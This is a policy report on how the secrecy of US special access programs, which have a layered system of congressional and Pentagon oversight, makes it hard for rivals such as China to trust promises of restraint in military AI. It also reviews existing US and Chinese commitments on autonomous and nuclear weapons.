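# Special Access Programs and Transparency: How Secrecy in Military AI Affects Rivals' Trust in Restraint

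## What is a special access program, and what would restraint in military AI mean?

A special access program (SAP) is a set of security rules that the United States government adds to the ordinary rules for classified information to protect its most sensitive military and intelligence secrets. The Pentagon developed its stealth bomber under such rules, and it could develop military artificial intelligence under them too. This secrecy makes it hard for rivals to trust a promise of restraint. Suppose the United States announces that it will not build drone swarms that choose and attack people without a human decision. Officials in Beijing know that the Pentagon could build such a swarm inside a SAP, where only a short list of Americans would know of the work and none of them could admit to it. Most of what Beijing could observe would be the same whether the announcement was true or false. Washington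 has the same difficulty when the promise comes from Beijing.

The example is invented, but secret military work with AI is routine. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Department of Defense was about to move its classified AI work off the models of Anthropic, an American company. Officials also described early deployments of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI) that had been tuned for military use.

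### Classification and what a SAP adds

US officials grade secrets by the harm that disclosure would do. President Obama's executive order *Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets the basic rules. Information is Confidential if an official can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular information.

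Hundreds of Pentagon officials can make the initial decision to classify something, and they do it inconsistently. Military officials complain of high error rates and frequent over-classification, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't infer much about how dangerous something is from its secrecy.

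SAPs add a further layer of protection. The Department of Defense's rulebook, *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), defines a SAP as "a system of enhanced security measures for sensitive capabilities or information". The term refers to the protection itself, although the word "program" suggests a project with a budget and a product at the end. Several offices can use one SAP to protect similar secrets, and a single weapon can gain new SAP-protected secrets as it moves from research to the field.

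Access to an SAP requires more than a security clearance. Someone who already has access must nominate the candidate and vouch for what he or she would contribute. The candidate must hold a current Secret or Top Secret clearance, accept random counterintelligence polygraph tests, and sign an additional nondisclosure agreement. A designated official then approves or refuses the request, and the department records everyone's access in a single database.

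SAP work happens in rooms that security officials have accredited, on computer networks that the Department of Defense maintains for SAP information. When several programs share a building and not everyone there knows about all of them, the department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires separate areas inside the building. Some programs also use cover, a false or misleading public explanation of what a person, site or contract is for. The Federation of American Scientists (2013), a research group that follows government secrecy, lists cover among the measures a SAP may add.

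The extra controls also hinder the Pentagon itself. John Plumb, then its senior official for space policy, said they "make it very difficult to talk back and forth even between components", in Government Executive's *Some secret military programs are getting a little less secret* (2024). If one part of the Pentagon struggles to learn what another part is doing, a foreign intelligence service probably struggles more. An American diplomat who has to vouch for a promise of restraint may struggle too, and could in good faith deny the existence of a program that does exist.

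SAPs differ in how much the government admits about them:

- **Acknowledged:** the government admits that the program exists, but keeps its technologies, materials and techniques secret.
- **Unacknowledged:** the existence of the program is itself a secret, and people inside may not confirm it to anyone without access.
- **Waived:** an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has exempted from the standard reports to Congress, so that only a few senior members learn of it.

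A program can remain a SAP after it becomes public. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, describes how this happened with the B-2 stealth bomber. Early work on shaping aircraft to scatter radar waves was unclassified and drew on a theory that a Soviet engineer had published. From 1977 the Pentagon kept such work secret. Defense Secretary Harold Brown disclosed the stealth work in 1980, and the public saw the finished bomber in November 1988, but the B-2 remained a SAP throughout, and many of the innovations behind it are still secret.

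Whether a program is acknowledged probably matters more to a foreign government than what Congress is told about it. The government can raise an acknowledged program in talks, watch its bases and propose limits on its numbers, but it cannot name an unacknowledged one. Asking will not help much either. Under the White House order, when someone requests records whose existence is secret, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has them. To protect the secret, agencies must also give this answer when they have no such records, so a refusal does not reveal whether the records exist.

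Unless the president authorizes someone else, the order allows only six officials and their principal deputies to create a SAP: the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, and the secretaries of defense, state, energy and homeland security. They may do so only if a statute requires the program or if they make a specific finding that the information faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that the normal access rules for its classification level would not protect it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) applies essentially the same test to the department's most sensitive information on advanced systems, technologies and operations.

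That test depends on how exposed the information is, not on the kind of weapon, so it can cover AI without naming it. An AI project might not need its own SAP, because Pentagon policy is to fit new secrets into existing SAPs wherever possible and to create new top-level groupings only rarely. A foreign agency that obtained the name of every SAP could therefore watch the list for years and still miss a new AI weapon.

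Other governments have similar arrangements under other names, and China and Russia keep closed weapons programs of their own. Within the United States, the intelligence agencies call theirs controlled access programs. The Pentagon's rules also cover SAP information that belongs to foreign governments, which can decide which Americans may see it.

### Not building, not deploying, not using

In this report, restraint means a state's choice not to build, deploy or use a military capability that it could have. A country without the engineers or computing power to make a drone swarm is not showing restraint when it doesn't build one.

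The swarm illustrates all three choices. A government might promise not to build it at all. It might build and test prototypes but promise to keep them away from its fighting units. Or it might give the swarm to those units but promise to limit how they use it, for instance by having an officer approve every attack on a person. People often use a phrase like "we will not have killer robots" for any of these promises, so a rival who hears it cannot be sure which one the speaker has made.

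The Pentagon already makes similar distinctions within its SAPs. When developers expect a secret capability to have some operational effect within 36 months, they are supposed to share information about it with military planners. This step, which the Department of Defense calls inclusion, gives commanders knowledge of the capability but no authority to deploy or use it. A later step, apportionment, lets commanders write the capability into their plans and settles who must approve its deployment and its use. Lawyers must complete a written review of the weapon before apportionment. Final approval can rest with the secretary of defense or the president.

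American officials could therefore document each kind of restraint internally. Their files might show that no program exists, that a program exists but commanders have no authority to deploy its product, or that commanders may deploy it only under narrow conditions. A rival sees none of these files, so it has to judge by what would happen if the promise failed, which differs for each kind of restraint. A state that has never built the swarm needs time to develop one, perhaps years, and a rival might notice. A state with tested prototypes in storage needs much less time. A rule about use can change with a single order or a software update, and the rival might learn of the change only during an attack. With AI, even the gap between building and deploying can be narrow, because software can be copied in minutes and the drones that carry it may already be in service for some other task.

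A promise not to build is therefore the most valuable kind to a rival, but it is also hard to demonstrate. When the Pentagon closes a SAP, it may archive the program's contents, which keeps the old protections in force. If the United States began a secret swarm program and then cancelled it out of restraint, the cancellation would be strong evidence of good intentions, but under these rules it could remain secret along with the weapon.

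### AI systems and AI-derived capabilities

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir Technologies built for the Pentagon, helps commanders follow a battlefield, combine intelligence and direct forces. It is an AI system in the plain sense that the AI is part of the product and runs while soldiers use it. A system of this kind leaves traces because it has a supplier, a budget and many users, and journalists write about it.

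Those traces can also fade. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by late November the office's public website named only two officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven. These changes did not put Maven inside a SAP, but they suggest how easily outsiders can end up seeing less of a program even without one.

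AI systems are also hard to understand, even for people with full access to them. The title of Just Security's *The Double Black Box* refers to the combination of government classification and opaque algorithms. The opacity of the algorithms matters most for promises about use. A government may sincerely forbid a system to attack in certain conditions and still not be certain that the system will comply. In that case, even an honest official with full access could not give a rival the assurance it wants.

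An AI-derived capability, by contrast, is a military advantage that AI helped to find or design, whether or not the finished product contains any AI. For example, a model might find a mathematical flaw in the cipher that protects a rival's military messages. The discovery might fill a few pages. Codebreakers could then exploit the flaw with conventional software, and nothing in their work would show that AI had been involved.

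An outsider has much less to look for in a case like this than with the B-2. To build it, Northrop turned a closed car factory near Los Angeles into a secure plant and needed clearances for thousands of new workers, as Collier recounts. Work on the cipher flaw takes a handful of people and time on computers that also do ordinary work, and nobody has to test it in the open air. Even when the flaw is used, the state whose messages are being read may see nothing wrong. The owner also cannot reveal the flaw to show good faith, because the rival would change the cipher and the owner would lose the advantage.

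Some AI-derived capabilities are harder to hide. If a model designs a better missile, someone still has to build and fly it, and satellites can watch the test range. But AI's part in the design stays hidden, and so does how quickly more designs might follow. A treaty that covered only weapons with AI on board would miss both the missile and the cipher flaw.

American policy on new AI models gives rivals another reason to wonder about US restraint. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026, directs several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. One of those agencies is the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The order also encourages developers to give the government and some critical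 infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days.

The order presents this as cybersecurity, and it has a good defensive rationale because people who run power grids want to find their weak points before an attacker does. But testers who measure how well a model finds flaws may well learn about some of those flaws. A rival cannot see whether the testers repair them, report them or keep them secret, and a suspicious rival will assume they keep them secret.

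### Reassurance, costly signals and verification

Reassurance is action meant to persuade a rival that one does not intend to gain a threatening advantage. A public promise is the easiest form of reassurance, but it is weak on its own because a government that plans to cheat can make the same promise.

A costly signal is an action that a state would not take if it planned to break its promise, because the action hurts a cheating state more than an honest one. For example, a government might demolish the only range where it could test a drone swarm, in full view of foreign satellites. This would cripple the program of a government that planned to cheat, while an honest government would lose only a range it did not need. The signal works only as long as the rival believes there was one range. If the rival suspects that an unacknowledged SAP hides a second one, it will think that a cheating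 government could demolish the first and keep testing. This suspicion can spoil the signal even if the second range does not exist.

Verification means using evidence, rather than trust, to check that a state is keeping a commitment. It concerns the state's actions, not its intentions. Inspectors can verify a limit on bombers by counting them on a runway. A promise not to build a secret AI weapon is harder to verify because inspectors would have to establish that no such weapon exists, potentially by searching every accredited room in the country, and the host has legitimate secrets in many of those rooms.

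The Pentagon has thought about arms inspections mainly from the perspective of the country being inspected. Its SAP policy makes the under secretary of defense for policy responsible for security "countermeasures associated with arms control and non-proliferation initiatives" that could affect SAPs. A country that keeps its promise has good reason to want such measures, since an inspector looking for one weapon may learn about another. But a country that breaks its promise would want them too, so an inspector who is refused access cannot tell from the refusal whether the country is hiding a violation.

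## Who can look inside these programs today?

Rivals have no right to inspect a SAP. Those who can look inside are mostly Pentagon officials, along with members of a few congressional committees and some of their staff. Congressional access still matters to a rival. If American lawmakers would learn of a secret drone swarm and could stop it, they provide a check from outside the Pentagon on a promise not to build one, even though the rival cannot observe that check. The rival otherwise has only the word of the officials who run the program.

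### One program from proposal to closure

Suppose Air Force engineers want to develop the swarm in secret. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, the Air Force asks the department's central SAP office to open a "SAP project" and then has 45 days to submit a plan. The plan must describe the secret in plain language, explain why ordinary classification would not protect it, propose whether to acknowledge the program, and set criteria for ending the protection. It does not have to cover the program's effect on promises the United States has made abroad. The instruction does call for information on "impacts to foreign relations" when an office wants to move an existing secret from one SAP to another.

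A working group of the heads of the Department of Defense's SAP offices reviews the plan. Disagreements go up to a Senior Review Group and, if necessary, to the SAP Oversight Committee, which the deputy secretary of defense chairs. The department's directive lists twenty committee members, all Pentagon officials or senior officers. The State Department, which would have to negotiate any agreement on restraint, has no seat on the committee.

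If the working group considers the swarm new, the deputy secretary must approve the protection, and the Pentagon's general counsel reviews any plan that would create a new SAP. If the group decides it resembles something the department already protects, the director of the central office can place it in an existing SAP with the group's agreement. A project that gets no decision within 210 days lapses unless a senior official grants more time.

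Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not start a SAP until it has notified the defense committees and 30 days have passed. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate, and the appropriations committees' defense subcommittees. Section 119 doesn't let the committees veto a program, but they can use the 30 days to ask questions, and Congress can later refuse to fund the work or ban it by law.

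The Pentagon's instruction specifies the 30-day wait only for a new "umbrella", the top level in its system of SAPs. When officials change what an existing SAP protects, they must notify the committees, but the instruction doesn't specify a wait. Since new secrets go into existing SAPs wherever possible, a new AI weapon could easily be added to one, and the committees might learn of it only after work had begun.

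Once the program is running, section 119 calls for a report by March 1 each year with a brief description of every SAP in the budget, its major milestones, its past spending and its projected costs for the next several years. A separate report, due February 1, justifies each new SAP and identifies existing programs with a similar technology or mission, which could help a committee notice two offices building the same weapon. But the reports are mainly about money and schedules, so a lawmaker could learn what the swarm cost and when it first flew without learning whether a person must approve each attack.

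According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress set the requirement for these two annual reports to end on December 31, 2021. But the Pentagon's 2024 instruction still treats reporting under section 119 as standard procedure, so the reports have probably continued. The note does not affect the 30-day wait.

Inside the Pentagon, a designated senior official must check that work on a special access program (SAP) stays within its approved scope. The Oversight Committee reviews all SAPs every year. It considers whether each secret still needs the extra protection, whether military commanders are ready to receive the capability, and whether to share it with other agencies or foreign governments.

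To close the program, the Air Force submits a proposal to the working group. The central office's director can approve most closures, but the deputy secretary must approve closing an umbrella program. The department then notifies Congress where the law requires it. If officials plan to declassify anything about the program or announce it publicly, section 119 normally requires them to tell the committees at least 14 days beforehand. So some lawmakers could know the Pentagon had cancelled the swarm while Beijing still suspected it existed.

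### Who in Congress sees what

The Pentagon's instruction sets different access rules for ordinary and waived SAPs. In the table below, "ranking member" means the senior member from the minority party.

| Person | Ordinary SAP | Waived SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chair or ranking member of a defense committee | Yes | Yes |
| Other member of a defense committee | Yes | Only if the secretary or deputy secretary of defense approves |
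| Professional committee staff | One per party may get access to all of them | Staff directors and one security manager |
| Member of Congress outside the defense and intelligence committees | Case by case, after the Pentagon consults committee leaders | Only if the secretary or deputy secretary approves |
| A lawmaker's personal staff | No | No |

The intelligence committees have similar access, but only to SAPs that the Pentagon has labelled as intelligence programs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can get access for specific projects.

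Even for an ordinary SAP, the committees depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them. A senator on the armed services committee may read about the swarm but cannot bring in a personal adviser who understands machine learning. The directive bars contractors from giving SAP material to any lawmaker without the central office's approval, so an engineer at the company building the swarm would need that approval to hand over documents showing that it had outgrown its original purpose.

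Even fewer people can look inside a waived program. Section 119 lets the secretary of defense leave information out of the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The secretary must still give that information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. Under the law, these committees comprise three panels in each chamber, so at most twelve lawmakers receive it. Budget justifications go only to the committees' staff directors.

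The secretary can waive the reports but not the 30-day notice. On a plain reading of the law, even a waived SAP therefore requires advance notice to Congress, though presumably only to this small group. The Oversight Committee must also reconsider every waiver each year. Still, most lawmakers who vote on the defense budget would not know that it included a waived program.

Congress has tried to ensure that the Pentagon can't avoid these rules by relabeling a program. PolicyRisk's *§119a Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* reprints the law on a lighter set of secrecy controls that the department can use without creating a SAP. The reporting requirements for programs under these controls are nearly the same as for SAPs. The main difference is that the secretary can start one before the 30 days are up if waiting would cause exceptionally grave damage, and must then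 notify the committees within 10 days. Since December 2021, the same section has barred the secretary and the director of national intelligence from taking any action that limits the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction, including SAPs.

Another gap concerned secret programs outside the departments that already had reporting rules. Congress addressed it in 2022 with *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, a section of the U.S. Code that applies even to programs the president orders directly. An agency may not spend money on a covered program until it has briefed the top Democrat and the top Republican in each chamber. Only those four people must be told, but the spending ban gives them a firmer guarantee of hearing about the program than section 119 gives the defense committees.

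### How the B-2 produced the reporting law

Congress wrote section 119 after a fight over the stealth bomber. Collier recounts that in the early 1980s only eight members of Congress, from the armed services and defense appropriations committees, knew about the stealth programs. Senator John Glenn, a former military pilot and astronaut, complained about money disappearing into secret contracts. He warned Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that refusing to declassify the B-2's cost was "eroding congressional support for the program".

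In 1986 Les Aspin, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Bill Dickinson, its senior Republican, wrote to Weinberger on the committee's behalf. They accepted that some programs had to stay secret but asked for basic figures on the B-2 and a secret cruise missile. Weinberger released some of the figures because he expected he would have to eventually. Journalists were also investigating the secret budget, and Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for his reporting on it.

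Congress then turned its requests into law. The defense authorization act for fiscal 1988 and 1989 ordered the defense secretary to disclose certain information about the B-2 while keeping some of the aircraft's features classified. The same act created section 119 in December 1987. A 1990 amendment added the 30-day wait, effective October 1991. Another 1990 amendment required the Pentagon to report most changes in a program's classification 14 days beforehand, instead of up to 30 days afterward as previously allowed.

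Collier considers this history evidence that Congress can oversee secret technology without exposing it. This is good evidence in the case of large weapons. Lawmakers of both parties could see that a great deal of money was being spent, and the cost eventually reached $44.7 billion for 20 aircraft. Cost had alarmed them, so the reporting law they wrote mainly requires information about cost. The search for a cipher flaw might cost too little to alarm anyone, and a cost report would give lawmakers little reason to ask how the Pentagon planned to use the discovery.

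### Where oversight has failed

Timber Wind shows that officials can misuse SAP protection even with the reporting law in force. It was a secret project to build a nuclear-powered rocket engine for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. In December 1992 the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit concluding that the officials in charge had not adequately justified making it a SAP. By then the Federation of American Scientists had exposed the project and complained about its secrecy. An unacknowledged AI program might have no such outside critic to prompt an audit. The Pentagon has since rebuilt its system for governing SAPs, so the case is weak evidence about how often such misuse happens now.

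Within the executive branch, the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives oversees classification. President Obama's order on classification gives the office's director access to SAPs, but an agency head can limit that access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone for the most sensitive programs. One or two people could investigate a specific complaint but could hardly monitor every SAP. The office also has no seat on the Pentagon's SAP governance bodies.

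Officials have also disputed the oversight office's authority. Vice President Dick Cheney's office stopped sending it classification data in 2003 and blocked an inspection in 2004. In 2007, the oversight office's director asked the attorney general to rule on whether Cheney's office had to comply, and the White House sided with Cheney. The dispute was not about a SAP, but it showed how little the oversight office could do without White House support.

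A more basic problem is that senior officials may prefer not to know what their own researchers are doing. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a researcher and a manager who want the same thing. Research can cause a scandal, and deploying the finished product, which the manager approves, can cause a second one. In each case, whoever authorized the step takes most of the blame, and the other takes a smaller share.

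To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a successful device is worth 10 points to each of them. Approving its deployment takes 6 points from the manager and 1.5 from the researcher. Whoever authorizes early research loses 3 points, and the research has an even chance of producing results that persuade the manager to go ahead.

- If the researcher asks permission, the manager expects 0.5 × (10 − 6) − 3 = −1, and refuses.
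- If she does the research secretly, she expects 0.5 × (10 − 1.5) − 3 = 1.25, so she goes ahead.
- If the manager knows nothing about the research, he pays only a quarter of its cost, or 0.75. He expects 0.5 × (10 − 6) − 0.75 = 1.25.

The manager is therefore better off not asking, even if he could learn everything without effort or expense, because once he knew, he would have to stop the work and lose the chance of a successful device. More inspections would not solve this problem if the person entitled to inspect has a reason not to.

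Joseph and Poznansky's main example is MKULTRA, the Central Intelligence Agency's search for a method of mind control. The agency's director, Allen Dulles, authorized it in 1953 and exempted its initial $300,000 from normal financial controls. The chemist in charge, Sidney Gottlieb, had people dosed with LSD without their knowledge. After one of them, Army employee Frank Olson, died, Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter but did not order a wider audit. Gottlieb later destroyed the project's files on a verbal order from Richard Helms, by then the agency's director.

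The case fits the model but does not prove it. Gottlieb never explained why he hid the details, so Joseph and Poznansky infer his motives from the circumstances. MKULTRA also began decades before section 119, in an agency with much looser controls than a modern SAP. Still, the case suggests that even a defense secretary could deny in good faith that a program exists and be wrong, because nobody in the department wanted the secretary to find out.

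### The case for narrow access

The officials who keep these lists short also have good reasons. Every additional person with access is someone a foreign intelligence service could recruit. People who leak large collections of documents may not understand how much damage a single page could do. Joseph and Poznansky argue that Congress might reasonably accept some risk of abuse for these reasons, especially where a rival could exploit a leaked secret. For example, even a picture of the B-2's shape could have helped Soviet engineers work out how to detect it.

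Joseph and Poznansky also argue that secrecy inside government produces valuable inventions that a more open agency would reject. In the 1950s the Air Force planned a reconnaissance satellite. Nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles thought the technology too unproven. He forbade building even a mockup without his specific approval. Some of the people involved then planned to cancel the project publicly and restart it in secret under the CIA. The result was CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite.

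This supports secrecy less than it first appears to, because the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed everyone that satellites worked and changed American officials' view of the idea. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as effectively a separate case. The Air Force might have built its satellite openly within the government once Sputnik had settled the main doubt.

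The security argument is stronger, especially for AI-derived capabilities. The Soviet Union would still have needed years of work after a spy learned the B-2's shape, whereas Beijing could quickly fix a flaw in a Chinese cipher if a spy revealed it. The argument supports limiting the technical details to a few people. It gives much less support to hiding from Congress that a program exists or what limits apply to its use, because lawmakers can judge those matters without the technical files.

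### AI oversight in the defense acts

Congress now uses the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, to supervise military AI. The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many are meant to get AI into use faster.

Section 1533 comes closest to routine inspection. It orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models' performance, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles. The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research and testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these limits may exclude the most powerful systems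 and the highest-stakes uses.

They would probably leave out most AI inside SAPs as well, because a SAP exists to keep the number of users small. A prototype swarm would be excluded both because it is a prototype and because it has few users. An AI tool that hundreds of people used across several SAPs could meet the definition, but the assessment would still be for the Pentagon's own use.

Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for much more capable AI, including systems that match human abilities across most tasks. The committee's report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and must include a strategy for governing such systems and keeping appropriate human control over decisions. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee and also sit on the SAP Oversight Committee, so they could take secret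 programs into account when they write AI policy. But the steering committee has no staff or budget of its own. The deadline for creating it was April 1, 2026, and by the end of June the Pentagon had published nothing to show that it existed.

Two other provisions could touch SAPs:

- **Section 1512** requires a policy on security and governance for all AI systems the Pentagon uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). "All" could include systems inside SAPs, but the policy deals with threats such as tampering and unauthorized access. A secure swarm could still break a promise of restraint.
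- **Section 1061** concerns the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use. If the deputy secretary waives these reviews, the Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days. The notice has to be unclassified and describe the weapon, though it can have a classified annex. It is hard to see how officials could write one for an unacknowledged SAP without revealing that the weapon exists.

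The fiscal 2027 act could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets and to let human operators intervene, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a database of failures and near misses. These records would be useful evidence of restraint because they could show whether soldiers followed the limits on a weapon's use.

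The draft would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. This may be the draft's best way to reach SAPs, since the Pentagon's SAP directive already has that office identify secret weapons programs for test oversight. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

None of this was law as of December 8, 2026. The House had passed its version in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on December 8. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber released a version that day and that the two still disagreed on some points. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final rules on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from the drafts.

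One provision in a House subcommittee's draft names SAPs directly. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes it as a roadmap for modernizing the Pentagon's Top Secret and SAP networks, including their AI computing infrastructure. The provision would make AI easier to run inside SAPs but would not give more lawmakers access to them.

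## What restraint have the United States and China promised, and what can each see of the other?

Congress can hold the Pentagon only to rules that exist, and no American law or policy forbids the drone swarm. No published Chinese rule forbids one either. Both governments have promised that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beyond that, the United States has set conditions for building autonomous weapons, and China has proposed a ban so narrow that few real weapons would fall under it. These are the main commitments as of early December 2026:

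| Commitment | Date | What it covers | Does it reach secret programs? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | January 2023; President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026 | Human judgment over the use of force; senior review of some weapons | Yes, within the Pentagon | Pentagon officials, with some reports to Congress |
| US statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons | December 2024 | Human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions | Yes, it has no exception for them | No dedicated body |
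| Biden–Xi statement | November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | It has no exception, but no detail either | Nobody |
| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised that November | Legal review, testing and senior oversight; the US has endorsed it, China has not | In principle | Nobody; each state chooses what to publish |
| REAIM summit documents | 2023, 2024 and 2026 | General principles; the US endorsed the first two, China only the first | They don't address the question | Nobody |
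| UN General Assembly resolutions | Since December 2023 | Calls for talks and for respect for international law | They bind no one | Nobody |
| China's proposed treaty | April 2018, with later papers | A ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, narrowly defined | It doesn't address the question | Nobody |
| Trump–Xi understanding | November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Neither side has explained | Nobody, as far as either side has disclosed |

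### Nuclear weapons

In Lima on November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described this as the first such agreement between the two countries. China had resisted a public declaration until then. A month earlier, a Biden memorandum had prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures. Congress then wrote a similar principle into the defense act for fiscal 2025, stating that AI should not weaken the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

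The promise covers only the decision itself, so both countries remain free to use AI to interpret radar data, estimate whether an attack is under way, or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a model's warning would still be the one deciding, though that may not reassure anyone.

No inspector can check the promise, and a secret program to automate a launch would be very hard to find. Even so, a rival has some reason to believe the promise, because few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them. Leaders have no similar selfish reason to keep a ban on autonomous drones, since breaking it might give them an advantage on the battlefield.

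### Autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each attack, so an officer who chooses the area, time and type of target before releasing a swarm could meet it.

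The directive has no exception for SAPs, so the secret swarm would have to go through its senior-level reviews. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the search for a cipher flaw. It also binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA.

Congress also requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees when it changes the directive, and the defense act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. A rival does not see the reviews or most of the reports.

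The directive may also change soon. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and requires a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the policy has never before had a fixed revision cycle. It supports an update and argues that the software linking sensors, decisions and weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. That definition could bring more software under review.

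Others fear the revision will loosen the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment.

The deadline passed on September 3, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the public version. A foreign government therefore has to judge a rule that the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite, which it can do without a vote in Congress. Yearly reviews might keep the rule up to date with the technology, but they could also make it less reassuring to a rival, because a limit that officials reconsider every year is weak evidence of what they will do in three years.

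Diplomats also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, although these terms describe different degrees of human control. Two governments could therefore sign a ban on "autonomous weapons" and sincerely disagree about whether it covered the swarm.

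China's position shows how much depends on the definition. In April 2018 its diplomats at the United Nations talks in Geneva called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They did not propose a ban on developing them. In a paper that month they listed five features of the weapons they had in mind:

- enough force to kill
- no human involvement during the whole task
- no way to stop the weapon once it starts
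- indiscriminate effects
- the ability to learn and extend its own functions beyond what people expect

A swarm with an off switch would fall outside that description. So would nearly any weapon a competent army would want, since commanders have little use for one they can't stop. China's later papers add broader language. In a 2021 position paper, China urged states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It stated these as principles and did not name any weapon that it would itself give up.

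### Declarations and votes

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. These states say they will review weapons for legality, test systems for their intended uses, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and keep the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The original draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 dropped that passage. The declaration has no inspectors and no reporting schedule. States promise to publish "appropriate" information about what they have done, so each decides what is too secret to release.

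The United States and China, the two powers with the most to restrain, stopped endorsing the documents from the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits as those documents became more specific. Both countries endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries signed, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

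US votes in the General Assembly show a similar drift. The United States voted for the first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, when China abstained, and voted against a later one in 2025. These votes created no obligations, but they may still affect what Beijing believes, because a government that stops supporting mild, unenforceable language is presumably less interested in limits. The United States could also simply object to negotiating limits at the United Nations.

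### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI moved up their agenda. Most of what they agreed concerns communication. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Officers from both militaries met in Washington on November 2 and 3. China's defense ministry said they discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain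 coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

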